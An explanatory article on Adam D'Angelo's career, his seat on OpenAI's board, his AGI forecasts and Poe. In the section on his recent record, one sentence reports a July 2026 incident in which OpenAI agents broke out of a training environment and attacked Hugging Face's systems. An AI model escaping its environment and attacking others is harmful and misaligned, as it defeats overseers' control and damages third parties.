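# Adam D'Angelo's public statements on AGI, AI progress and safety

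## Who is Adam D'Angelo, and where has he spoken about AI?

Adam D'Angelo (born 1984) is an American programmer and entrepreneur who was Facebook's first chief technology officer. In 2009 he co-founded the question-and-answer website Quora, which he ran until November 2026. He has sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, since 2018. In November 2023 he was one of four directors who voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the only one of the four who kept his seat after Altman returned. He is one of the few people with a formal say in how OpenAI develops AI, and he has had it longer than any other current director. He has given his views on AI in a talk, some short posts and a handful of interviews.

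### From Facebook to Poe

D'Angelo taught himself to program in middle school, on a computer that his father, a college professor, had brought home for work. At Phillips Exeter Academy, a boarding school in New Hampshire, he and his classmate Mark Zuckerberg built a music player as their senior project. In *Adam D'Angelo* (2025), an episode of record producer Rick Rubin's podcast Tetragrammaton, he explained that the program kept statistics on what its user played, learned which songs tended to follow which, and picked the next one. They also had an idea for a version that would use collaborative filtering, which would pool everyone's listening data and recommend songs based on what people with similar taste played. He also studied computer science at the California Institute of Technology, and won silver medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics in 2002 and at the world finals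 of the main university programming contest in 2004.

In the summer of 2004 he moved into the house in Palo Alto where Zuckerberg and others were working on Facebook, then a network for college students. His own project there was Wirehog, a program for sharing files among friends. He told Rubin that it grew by about 5% a week for a while, but Facebook grew faster, and it began to seem a bad idea to attach the legal risk of file sharing to a business that was working. He went back to college for a year, then returned. Asana's *Adam D'Angelo*, an official biography, says he was at Facebook from June 2005 to June 2008, and was chief technology officer from November 2006. Dustin Moskovitz, another of Facebook's founders, co-founded Asana, which sells software for managing work, and D'Angelo has been on its board since December 2008.

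He started Quora in June 2009 with Charlie Cheever, a former Facebook engineer, and they opened it to the public a year later. Users of the site answer each other's questions. In May 2012 D'Angelo contributed $20 million of his own money to a $50 million funding round for the company. By 2020 about 300 million people a month were visiting the site.

In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Quora launched Poe, a platform that gives users access to AI models and bots from many companies, including OpenAI, and from independent creators. Most of those bots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. This lets them answer questions and write essays or computer code. According to Laffaz's *Quora Cuts Staff Across Teams as CEO Pushes AI Platform Poe*, an undated news report on layoffs, D'Angelo wrote on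 Quora's blog that the question-and-answer site was profitable and had stopped subsidising Poe. In November 2026 he handed the job of chief executive to John Peacock and became executive chair of Quora's board.

### His seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. D'Angelo has his own working definition, based on remote jobs.

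OpenAI has mainly pursued AGI through scaling, which means improving models by training them with more computing power and data. For years, bigger training runs have produced more capable models in a fairly regular way. They have also become very expensive, and in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to help pay for them.

OpenAI's present structure dates from 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and its subsidiary is now OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. After the reorganisation, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares and the sole right to appoint its directors. Each has its own board, and a person can sit on just one of them.

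D'Angelo sat on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists him as an independent director of the Foundation and says that all the Foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also serve on the Group's board. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security decisions across OpenAI, and he attends the Group's board meetings but cannot vote. OpenAI also promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. It did not say who, so it could have been D'Angelo.

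On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI until 2021 on making AI systems act as people intend, would join its board and be only a non-voting observer at the Group. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website where critics grade the company on the year since its reorganisation, calls this the bare minimum but agrees that it met the requirement.

D'Angelo still seems to have held seats on both OpenAI boards in late 2026, although OpenAI's announcement about Christiano does not mention him. OpenAI's structure page lists eight Foundation directors. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026, and Christiano brought the Foundation's board to eleven, the size that *OpenAI Report Card* gives for the autumn. The report card also calls D'Angelo a board member and states that everyone except Kolter and Christiano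 sits on both boards. Stephanie Palazzolo, of the technology news site The Information, included him on the board in an organisation chart she updated on 16 July. These sources fit together only if he still held both seats, and it is hard to see how he could have left so prominent a board without anyone reporting it.

D'Angelo has served on OpenAI's board continuously. When Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, OpenAI (2024) listed D'Angelo, Larry Summers and Bret Taylor as the three existing directors. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes him as the longest-serving director and a member of the Safety and Security Committee.

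### The record in order of date

- December 2019: a talk in Tokyo. D'Angelo had been an OpenAI director for more than a year, but neither ChatGPT nor Poe existed yet.
- May 2023: his signature on the CAIS statement, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He endorsed the sentence along with many others in the field, Altman included.
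- 20 August to 25 October 2023: five posts on the social network X. Two are about the place of AGI in history. One recommends an article against a pause, meaning a halt to the training of more powerful AI systems. The last two concern Poe and small AI companies.
- March 2024: an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually called a16z, about his companies and the direction of AI.
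- 30 April 2025: the conversation with Rubin, at two hours and five minutes a long one. Much of it is about his early life and Facebook. Tetragrammaton also lists personalisation, the future of knowledge sharing, and AI's possible effects on society among its subjects.
- November 2025: a debate on an a16z podcast with Amjad Masad, the head of the AI coding company Replit, about how near AGI is.

Two more interviews are undated by their publishers. South Park Commons, a San Francisco community and investment fund for people starting companies, published *The Origin Story of Facebook, Quora & OpenAI*. It covers Facebook, Quora, D'Angelo's early belief in OpenAI and what the publisher calls the recursive nature of AI, a phrase that usually refers to AI systems helping to build better ones. In the video *AGI Icons 2*, D'Angelo is interviewed by Jonathan Siddharth, the chief executive of Turing,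 which supplies AI developers with human experts who help to train and test their models. According to its chapter list, the video starts with about ten minutes on what AGI is and how soon it might arrive, then covers Quora, coding and, for three minutes and 39 seconds, AI safety.

The record from 2026 is mostly company business, such as the change of chief executive at Quora. D'Angelo's debate with Masad appears to be his latest long public discussion of AGI. It came before events such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke out of a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An interview from 2025 can show how he thought about risk in general, but not what he thought of that incident.

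### How much weight the sources can bear

D'Angelo's posts on X are the easiest of his statements to quote and probably the easiest to read too much into. The five posts total about 160 words, and other people selected them. When the board removed Altman, outsiders trying to find out why searched for anything its members had written about the dangers of AI, and shared these posts of D'Angelo's. A search for his views on another subject, such as databases, would have given a different impression of him. The posts do have an advantage over interviews, because he chose the subjects and wrote the words himself.

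Who interviewed D'Angelo matters, because some of the interviewers had a commercial interest in AI. a16z interviewed him in March 2024, two months after Quora announced that it had raised $75 million from the firm, chiefly to develop Poe. a16z had also invested in Replit, so it had a stake in both sides of the 2025 debate. Masad did come to that debate to disagree, though, and an opponent can draw out reasons that a friendly host doesn't ask for. Turing makes money when AI developers need human experts, and it advertises its interview as explaining why AI still relies on skilled professionals. Rubin had no obvious commercial interest in AI, but he is a generalist and spent a good part of his two hours on how Facebook began.

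D'Angelo also had a commercial interest in what he said about AI. He was running Poe during all the interviews from March 2024 to November 2025, and Poe does better if AI keeps improving and if people want many different models instead of one. He may be right to predict rapid progress and a wide variety of models, but he would have had reason to predict both whatever he believed. Those predictions are therefore weaker evidence of his private judgment than a remark that was awkward for Poe or OpenAI would be.

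*OpenAI Report Card* reports, citing documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, and that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the reorganisation. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also hold shares in Cerebras. The site calls this part of a pattern of self-dealing. The shares alone do not show that D'Angelo played any part in the contract, but they give him a financial interest in continued spending on computing power, which is relevant when he argues that scaling will keep working.

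Confidentiality limits what D'Angelo can say, whoever interviews him. Company directors have a legal duty to keep what they learn in the boardroom private, and every dated item above comes from his time on OpenAI's board. There is no earlier set of statements on AI to compare them with. He can talk freely about the technology in general, but much less freely about OpenAI's unreleased models, its safety reviews or his reasons for a vote. The pressure to say little has probably grown. Inside Philanthropy reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, and American securities law restricts what a company and its insiders may say around such a sale. By the autumn, California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission were also investigating the company, and a director's casual remark could become evidence. So when D'Angelo is silent about a risk, outsiders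 can't tell whether he isn't worried about it or is worried but unable to say so.

A smaller problem is that the text publishers put around D'Angelo's interviews could easily be mistaken for his own words. The one quotation on Turing's page, which describes AGI as a smooth journey of exponential progress, is Siddharth's, and the line about recursion is a summary by South Park Commons.

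## When does he expect AGI, and why does he think progress will continue?

In November 2025, D'Angelo expected AI to be able to do the work of remote employees within about five years, so by around the end of 2030. He expects progress to continue mainly because he thinks the field has enough money and talent to deal with any obstacles. He was already sure in 2023 that AGI was coming, but his posts from that year don't define AGI or say when he expected it.

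On 20 August 2023 he wrote on X that AGI would arrive "in our lifetimes" and would probably be the most important event in the history of the world. Five days later he predicted that "we (or our artificial descendants)" would divide history into the time before and after AGI, as people now separate prehistory from modern times.

D'Angelo was in his late thirties, so "our lifetimes" could mean forty years or more. Comparing the posts with his 2025 forecast therefore doesn't show that his timeline had shortened, because he may have had five or ten years in mind all along. The phrase about artificial descendants suggests that he could imagine AI systems one day taking over from humans, though he didn't say whether he would welcome it.

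D'Angelo once thought AI was a long way off. In *Bringing AI to the Masses* (D'Angelo and George, 2024), an interview published by a16z with David George, a general partner at the firm, he recalled trying to build AI products in college and finding that the technology wasn't ready. He worked on social networks instead, which he saw as almost an alternative to AI, because if a computer couldn't do something, the internet could connect you to a person who could.

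### The argument from scaling

George asked D'Angelo which advances in language models excited him most, and D'Angelo said scale. He thought the existing approach could go much further, and George asked whether the scaling laws would hold.

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. In the simplest version, a model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the computing power that went into training it:

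L = aC^(−b)

Here L is the error, C is the computing power, and researchers estimate the constants a and b from data. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power cuts the error by about 11%. Cutting it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Steady gains therefore need enormous increases in spending. The formula doesn't show where the money or the data will come from, or how much more useful a model becomes when its error falls by 11%.

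D'Angelo answered that the laws had held so far. He expected "road bumps", some of which would probably take very creative breakthroughs to get past. But many of the smartest and most determined people in the world were working on AI, with a huge amount of money behind them, and he thought that was enough to overcome the obstacles. He predicted that exponential progress would continue for many years.

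D'Angelo's argument relies on people making breakthroughs as well as on the scaling laws. He was betting that when simple scaling ran into trouble, somebody would find a way around it.

Elsewhere in the interview, he explained why he expects investment to continue. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars, so only a few companies can do it, and they can earn good profits. A company that falls a year behind has so many competitors, some of them giving their models away, that it can't build a good business on the technology alone. The leaders therefore have to keep spending to stay ahead. D'Angelo and George agreed that each new generation of models also opens up bigger markets, which makes the next round of spending easier to justify. The argument is weakest in assuming that better models will keep opening bigger markets. If a new generation cost several times as much as the last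 and customers hardly noticed the difference, investors would have good reason to stop.

Effort doesn't guarantee a solution, let alone one by a particular date. Self-driving cars attracted plenty of money and talent too. Many executives and engineers predicted that fully autonomous cars would be widespread long before now, and Cruise, one of the best-funded companies, gave up. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. Nine years later there was still no sign of it. AI improved a great deal in both fields, but the last part of the job was much harder than it had looked.

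D'Angelo can reasonably say that language models are a better case. Researchers can try many ideas at once and find out within weeks whether one works, without putting an untested car on a public road. That makes extra money more likely to produce extra progress. But his argument is also very hard to prove wrong. Any obstacle can count as a road bump until it has lasted for years, and he didn't say how long would be too long. Nor did he say what was growing exponentially. It could be computing power, revenue or the difficulty of the tasks models can do, and these need not grow at the same rate.

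His forecast held up well over the next year. OpenAI released o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Wiblin (2026), a podcast episode by Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how these models persuaded much of the AI world in early 2025 that AGI was close. As D'Angelo had predicted, a creative step kept progress going. But the models also show that developers needed more than bigger training runs, so they support his faith in the field better than his enthusiasm for scale.

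### What he said in November 2025

By the second half of 2025, according to Wiblin, people expected AI to transform the world even later than they had before the reasoning models. In October, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, dismissed AI agents as "slop". Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, for instance by writing and running code.

The following month, a16z's podcast debate *Amjad Masad & Adam D'Angelo*, hosted by Erik Torenberg, began with this pessimism. D'Angelo said he didn't know what people were talking about and denied that progress had slowed. He thought models were now held back less by their intelligence than by context (the information a model has while it works) and computer use (operating ordinary software through a screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does). He expected developers to solve both within one to two years, which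 means by November 2027 at the latest.

D'Angelo had good evidence that AI was still improving. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, had recently made the same case to Torenberg in the episode *Is AI Stalling Out?* Labenz cited a hundredfold growth in context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), reasoning good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and big improvements in vision and computer use. He suggested that people were confusing whether AI was good for them with whether it was getting more capable.

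D'Angelo defines AGI as AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. People could check whether AI meets this definition without deciding whether it understands or is conscious. The definition excludes jobs such as plumbing and nursing, which would need robots. Without a definition, forecasts of AGI are almost impossible to compare. In April 2025, a month before D'Angelo's interview on South Park Commons' podcast *Minus One*, the investor Vinod Khosla appeared on the same podcast and was convinced that AGI had already arrived, though he and D'Angelo may have agreed completely about what models could do at the time.

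The definition is still demanding, because remote workers include accountants, animators, software engineers, therapists and people who run companies from home. An AI that could do nine remote jobs in ten would change the economy enormously but still not meet the definition. a16z summarises his forecast as five years to "automating remote work", which blurs the difference between an AI being able to do a job and employers using it for that job. Employers might take years longer, because they would first have to trust the AI, change how they work and perhaps persuade a regulator.

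If context and computer use are solved by late 2027, D'Angelo's forecast would leave about three years for everything else, which makes the two dates easier to reconcile.

The most important technical question here is probably whether context is as tractable as he thinks. A new employee arrives with very little context and picks it up over months, by making mistakes and noticing what annoys the boss. Dwarkesh Patel, another podcast host, argues that language models can't learn on the job like this. Web Directions' *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* summarises his case. A model can adapt to a user during a session but usually loses what it learned when the session ends. Developers could have it write itself a summary to read next time, but Patel thinks this is too brittle to preserve rich experience that nobody has put into words.

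If Patel is right, bigger context windows and better search tools won't be enough, and D'Angelo's estimate of one to two years looks optimistic. D'Angelo had told George that people have knowledge that isn't on any website or in any book. D'Angelo could answer that a model needs only enough context to do the job well, and can make up for some of what's missing by reading far more than any employee could. Who is right may vary by job. Most of the context for a tax return is on paper, while managing a difficult client depends on years of conversations.

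### Masad's objections

Masad's main objection was that developers were brute-forcing intelligence without understanding it. On another a16z podcast in October 2025, he had distinguished true AGI, which would learn and adapt across fields as a human mind does, from what he called functional AGI. A functional AGI would learn from real-world data and complete tasks with verifiable results. Developers could use it to automate a large part of all labour, one sector at a time. He thought the industry was on track for functional AGI, but he doubted that anyone would ever build true AGI.

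D'Angelo has a simple answer, because he defines AGI by what it can do, regardless of how it came to do it. A system built by brute force that could do every remote job would count as AGI by his definition, even if nobody understood why it worked. The two men's views are closer than the debate billing suggests, since both expect AI to automate a great deal of work soon.

Masad's objection still challenges D'Angelo's forecast in one respect, because the forecast covers any remote job. Brute force works best where developers can collect plenty of examples and check the answers automatically, as they can when code passes or fails its tests. Much remote work has no such check. A marketing strategy, for example, can take a year to evaluate, and even then people argue about whether it worked. Jobs also change, and someone has to do the new ones before there is any data about them. A system that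 needs fresh training for each kind of task could therefore automate a large share of remote work without ever reaching all of it.

Another objection was that AI progress depends on human experts. a16z lists one chapter of the episode as "We are in a human expertise regime". Early language models improved mostly by training on more internet text. Developers now also pay specialists to write examples, grade answers and design practice tasks. If every new skill requires another team of specialists, progress depends partly on hiring and will be slower in fields where experts are scarce or can't explain what they do.

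D'Angelo's argument about money and talent partly addresses this. Developers can hire experts, and a model that has learned a skill can use it in millions of conversations at once, so even expensive training may be worth the cost. But this argument holds only if the number of skills is manageable. Remote work includes thousands of specialities, many too small for anyone to bother training a model on.

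Masad also worried about entry-level jobs. AI may be able to do a beginner's work before it can do an expert's, and an expert who can direct dozens of agents has little reason to hire a beginner. But a profession's next experts start as beginners. The episode's notes mention a "missing middle" in the job market. If models also need experts to teach them, companies that use AI instead of hiring beginners could cut off the supply of people who improve AI. a16z titled the chapter on this "The Expert Data Paradox".

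An exchange from 2024 shows how this could happen. George said a language model might do for a few cents the work a lawyer charges $1,000 an hour for, if somebody double-checked it. D'Angelo agreed, and added that many customers would accept a small chance of error for a tenth or a hundredth of the price. Whoever checks the work has to be good enough to spot the mistakes, so this arrangement still needs senior lawyers but leaves junior ones with much less to do.

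If D'Angelo's timeline is right, the problem Masad raises might not last long. Training an expert takes a decade or more in many professions, so if AI can do the expert's job too by 2030, a shortage of new experts won't have had time to slow AI development. The people who couldn't find a first job would be no better off. But if D'Angelo is wrong by ten or fifteen years, the shortage could be serious, and employers who believed him would have helped cause it.

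### AI that improves AI

D'Angelo may also expect fast progress because AI can help build better AI. He discussed this with Aditya Agarwal, a partner at South Park Commons and an early Facebook engineer, in the interview published on 7 May 2025. South Park Commons says D'Angelo believes that "the recursive nature of AI" is grounded in a first-principles approach. This suggests he sees recursion more as a consequence of what AI is than as a trend he has noticed, though it doesn't imply any particular speed.

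Recursion makes progress accelerate only if each generation of AI speeds up research by more than the amount of research needed for the next generation grows. If each generation makes research r times as fast, and the next takes d times as much research to build, the wait between generations changes by a factor of d/r each time. If r is 2 and d is 1.5, a wait of twelve months shrinks to nine and then to less than seven. If r is 1.5 and d is 2, it grows to sixteen and then to more than twenty-one, even though AI is still improving itself. Progress also depends on chips, because researchers have to run experiments. An AI that writes code ten times as fast as a person won't make research ten times as fast if everyone is still waiting for computers.

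Recursion, in which AI builds better AI, would help connect D'Angelo's modest-sounding definition with his claim about the most important event in history. AI research is mostly a job that people can do remotely, so an AI that met his definition could do the work of the people who built it, and developers could run many thousands of copies. Automating remote accountancy would have a big economic effect, but automating AI research as well could lead to much bigger changes.

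Patel describes another route. If AIs could learn on the job, copies working across the economy could pool what they learned, and their abilities might grow very quickly even without better research. He thinks the ability to learn on the job is what AIs still lack, so he sees reason to expect slow progress first and possibly very fast progress later.

### How the forecast looked a year later

The mood changed again almost as soon as the debate ended. Within two months of calling agents slop, Karpathy called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". In a later episode, Wiblin reviewed the evidence of acceleration since then. He found it impressive but less decisive than it first looked, and said that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. D'Angelo was right to disagree with the pessimists on the narrow question of whether AI had stalled in late 2025.

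The most relevant measurement for his definition is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. This is much harder than answering exam questions, because the agent has to deliver a finished product. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave newer scores for two of its own models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

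| When | AI system | Projects done at least as well as by a professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at the index's launch | 2.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about thirteen months. D'Angelo's forecast is much harder to call wild now than it was in 2025, when someone looking only at the 2.5% could fairly have done so.

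Still, a score of 41.3% on the index doesn't mean that AI is 41.3% of the way to AGI as D'Angelo defines it. Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on most of the projects, and the remaining ones may be the hardest, so it would be rash to extrapolate the trend. The average also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. If a model is almost perfect at some kinds of project and hopeless at others, clients can safely give it the first kind, but if it succeeds about two times in five at every kind, somebody has to check all its work.

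A freelance project is also much simpler than a job. The client has already decided what they want, written it down and attached the files. An employee often has to work out what needs doing, remember earlier conversations with colleagues, and tell the boss when a plan is bad. Projects in the index therefore come with most of the context, which is one of the two things that D'Angelo said were holding the models back. The rise in scores is good evidence that agents have become better at producing finished work, but weaker evidence that they can find out for themselves what an employer needs.

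A closer test of his definition would be to put an agent into ordinary remote jobs for six months, with the same meetings and half-explained requests a new employee gets, and then ask the employers whether they want to keep it.

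## How does he think people and AI will share knowledge, and how does Poe reflect it?

D'Angelo expects people and AI to keep learning from each other, because people know things that a model can't work out no matter how intelligent it becomes. He had a version of this idea in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Poe grew out of this idea and a bet that people would want to use many different models through one app, though that bet has gone less well.

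### The loop he drew in 2019

In his 2019 Tokyo talk, *Knowledge Sharing and AI*, D'Angelo divided the history of media into four stages. Language, which he dated to 200,000 BC, let people pass on knowledge in stories. The printing press (1439) brought newspapers, books and encyclopedias, and the internet (1983) brought forums and blogs. The fourth stage was AI, and he gave Quora as an example.

Quora's AI matched questions to people with the expertise to answer them, and helped keep quality up as the site grew. D'Angelo wasn't claiming that it could answer questions itself.

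A slide headed "The Future: Accelerated Coevolution" shows a loop in which better AI improves knowledge sharing, which improves AI further, and so on up to the word "Singularity". The term usually means a point where technology advances too fast for anyone to predict what comes next. The slides don't explain how better sharing would improve AI, but training data is the obvious route, since language models learn from what people write. D'Angelo told Rubin on Tetragrammaton in 2025 that he expected Quora to be training material for AI. He said the law on this was a grey area and that Quora let its writers opt out.

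A loop like this doesn't have to end in a singularity. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads, through better sharing, to another improvement k times as large. The total gain from a first improvement of size 1 is then:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), if k is between 0 and 1

If k is 0.5, the gains shrink with each pass through the loop, and their total approaches twice the first improvement. The total grows without limit only if k is at least 1, and the slides give no reason to think it is.

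Better AI could also make sharing worse. People who get answers from a chatbot post fewer questions in public, so experts have fewer to answer. On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, the number of new questions fell steeply after ChatGPT came out.

### From published answers to chat

D'Angelo thought social networks could substitute for AI, much as a company can send a job abroad instead of automating it, and Quora did this for answering questions. He explained in D'Angelo and George (2024) that users tagged themselves with topics they knew about, and Quora sent them matching questions. The site could grow only as fast as good writers found time to answer. When an expert has twenty minutes to spare, it makes sense to publish the answer so thousands of people can read it.

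Quora then tested GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, by comparing its answers with those people had written on the site. GPT-3 often couldn't match the best human answer, but it could answer any question instantly and very cheaply. In an April 2023 interview with the news site Semafor, D'Angelo said AI's answers were "maybe" at the level of an average human, while Quora could often find the best expert in the world. He gave no scores or number of questions for the tests, so his account is better evidence of what persuaded him than of how good GPT-3 was.

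D'Angelo first thought of putting AI answers on Quora. But speed matters much less on a page that people will read for years than it does to someone with a new question, who might otherwise wait two weeks for an answer and who can ask a follow-up as soon as it arrives. In August 2022 he concluded that chat was the right format and that it needed a separate product. He thought Quora had adapted to mobile phones too slowly because it had treated them as one priority among many, and he feared the same would happen if he tried to fit chat into Quora. A small team started work on Poe.

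ChatGPT proved him right about chat three months later, while his team was still building Poe. But chat doesn't fit well with the loop he drew in Tokyo. In a company description on the job board HireNata, Quora says it shares intelligence "publicly on Quora and privately on Poe". A good answer on Quora can help everyone who looks for it later, while a good answer on Poe usually helps one person. D'Angelo wanted Poe's bots to cite the best Quora answers, and Quora to publish good answers from Poe.

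He also told George that Quora's format would suit AI better as the cost of running models got higher. George corrected this to "lower", and D'Angelo went along with him, but "higher" makes more sense. A model can write a fresh answer for everybody if each one costs a fraction of a cent, but if an answer costs $50, someone should publish it. Reasoning models can use far more computing power on a hard question than GPT-3 could, so there may now be more answers worth saving.

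### What people know that AI doesn't

D'Angelo thought people would always play some role because of the unwritten knowledge he had mentioned to George. He gave Rubin two examples: what it is like to live in a particular town, and how a band made a particular song. More intelligence doesn't help much here, since nobody can deduce what happened in a recording studio. He also told Rubin that AI was on its way to being better than humans at basically everything, which is compatible with this view because people would still be useful for reporting what they had witnessed.

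I find no flaw in that as far as it goes, but it doesn't guarantee Quora a role.

Once someone writes down what they know, AI can learn it, so people have to keep supplying new knowledge. D'Angelo hoped that Quora and Poe would carry that knowledge from people to AI, but a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users can already collect it directly. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with moving house tells it a good deal about the town. An AI could also interview people.

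He also expected people to matter because models hallucinate, meaning they make up false statements and present them as fact. He thought hallucinations would become rarer but never disappear, so readers would value knowing which person said something or which publication first printed it. He predicted products in which a model would sort through sources and quote them exactly, instead of blending them into an untraceable answer. A model can't do this reliably from memory, so developers would have to connect it to a database.

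That prediction has held up well. The main chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, although readers still have to open the link to check whether it supports the answer.

He was wrong about Google. He told George that it couldn't put answers with a few per cent chance of error on all its search results, and that this gave start-ups such as Perplexity an opening. Two months later Google began showing AI-written summaries above many results in the United States. It kept the feature even after one summary recommended putting glue on pizza.

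D'Angelo told Rubin that people may trust a human's answer more even when AI would say the same thing, because they can see who is speaking and judge whether that person ought to know. He likes to read Alan Kay on the history of Smalltalk, the programming language Kay created. But Quora doesn't require real names, and its users describe their own backgrounds. D'Angelo acknowledged that the company can't ensure that every answer is correct. It uses votes, comments and, more recently, AI to rank the better ones higher.

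### One app for many models

D'Angelo often compares Poe to a web browser. Before browsers, anyone who wanted to offer a service over the internet had to write software for both the users' computers and the servers. The browser gave users one program that could open any site, and he wanted Poe to do the same for AI. Lightspeed's *Highlights from #GenSF featuring Adam D'Angelo* (2024) reported nearly two dozen underlying models on Poe in June 2024. By April 2025, D'Angelo put the number at about 100.

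He expected a variety of models because developers have to make trade-offs. They choose what data to train a model on, how to tune it and what kind of instructions it should handle, and no set of choices suits everybody. He also told Semafor that chips were becoming more efficient, funding was growing and more models were open-source, all of which would help more groups build models.

A small group with a good model still needs apps for phones and computers, and a way to handle billing and taxes in many countries. D'Angelo thought most groups would do better to spend their money on the model and let Poe handle the rest. They could connect to Poe through its open API, an interface for outside programs. Playground did this after building its own image model while making an image editor. Other creators wrote instructions for an existing model, such as telling it to draw in an anime style.

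Creators also needed income, because answering each message to a bot costs money. On 25 October 2023, Poe began paying them a share of the revenue from new subscribers their bots brought in, PYMNTS reported. According to Tech.co, Poe added a price per message in April 2024, which D'Angelo presented as a way to cover running costs. Poe's guide for creators still listed both kinds of payment in 2026.

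In two posts on X about this programme that October, D'Angelo said he was especially excited about helping small research groups that had unusual talent but couldn't build and market a consumer app. He wrote that the programme should help access to AI "diffuse throughout the world more quickly" and bring small groups the revenue to train bigger models.

Poe might help small creators build bigger models, but hardly frontier models. Five months later, D'Angelo named only OpenAI, Google, "maybe Anthropic" and possibly Meta as able to afford the billions that those cost. He added Elon Musk's xAI when he spoke to Rubin, and thought the Chinese company DeepSeek was close. Quora's own funding from a16z was only $75 million. He thought companies behind the frontier could still build good businesses if they had something unusual to add, such as a tool or their own data, and that is a more realistic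 hope for Poe's small creators.

The concentration at the frontier was also a problem for Poe. Its customers pay Poe, and Poe pays the AI companies, but its most important suppliers can also sell to those customers directly. D'Angelo told Semafor in 2023 that OpenAI would eventually learn to make good consumer products, and he told George that most of the millions Poe spent on running models went to the large providers. He wanted as much of that money as possible to go to independent creators.

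His business gave him reasons to hold all these views. Poe benefits from a variety of models, and Quora benefits if people keep wanting answers from named humans. Quora was a customer of OpenAI while he sat on its board, and critics have alleged that Poe gave him a conflict of interest on the board. He also admitted that GPT-3 could instantly answer questions Quora's experts had no time for, and that OpenAI would learn to build consumer apps. These admissions are more persuasive because neither helped him sell anything.

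### How the bet looked in 2026

D'Angelo was right that no single company would win. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Google's Gemini had passed 750 million monthly users, compared with an estimated 810 million for ChatGPT in late 2025. But these people were using the companies' own products, and competition between models had not made most users want a separate app to choose among them.

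Purchase records suggest that Poe appeals to a small group of enthusiasts. YipitData's *46.5% of Poe Subscribers Paid for at Least Three AI Tools* used emailed receipts from a panel of American consumers between January 2024 and August 2026 and covered seven AI tools, including Poe, ChatGPT and Claude but not Gemini.

| | Poe subscribers (155) | Other paying AI users (104,538) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for at least three tools | 46.5% | 5.2% |
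| Also paid for a rival tool | 65.8% | 23.4% |
| Average number of tools paid for | 2.57 | 1.30 |

Of the 102 Poe subscribers who also paid for a rival app, 84.3% had a receipt from a rival at least 60 days after they first paid for Poe. Many seem to have treated Poe as an extra rather than the one app they needed. But the sample is small and leaves out people who subscribed to Poe through an app store, and receipts don't show how much people used the apps they paid for.

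The figures fit D'Angelo's 2025 description of Poe's users as early adopters and people who wanted many models. He said then that Poe had most of the market for using many AI products in one place, which may well have been true of a small market. a16z's notes to his debate with Masad mention everyday users "juggling multiple AIs", but people can do that with free versions, without a Poe subscription.

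Smartphones may be a better comparison than the early web. Phones have browsers, but Facebook and YouTube were big enough to get people to install separate apps, leaving the browser to smaller sites. The largest AI companies have got people to use their apps in much the same way.

When Quora stopped subsidising Poe in April 2026, D'Angelo also cut staff and, as Laffaz reported, left a smaller team to work on it. Contrary Research's *Quora* reports that the older site, which is built on human answers, had more than 400 million users as of August 2025, up from the 300 million monthly visitors he reported in Tokyo. This gives some support to his belief that people still want to read what other people write, but it doesn't show whether experts are still writing answers.

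Like Poe, OpenRouter offers many models through one service. It sells to software developers, and The Information reported in July 2026 that the payments company Stripe might buy OpenRouter. Developers have more use for such a service than most consumers do, because their software can send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it, without anyone having to choose a model.

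## What has he said about AI risk and OpenAI's mission, and how does his board record compare?

In 2023, D'Angelo publicly agreed that the risk of human extinction from AI deserves the world's attention and praised an argument against pausing AI research. He has said much less about OpenAI's mission, and he doesn't appear to have explained in public why he voted to remove Sam Altman. Most of what outsiders know about that vote comes from the people who voted with him.

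### The statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists him among its signatories as "CEO, Quora, and board member, OpenAI". His name appears on a copy of the page from 31 May 2023, the day after the statement's release. The organisation said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that it had verified signatories by email or personal contact.

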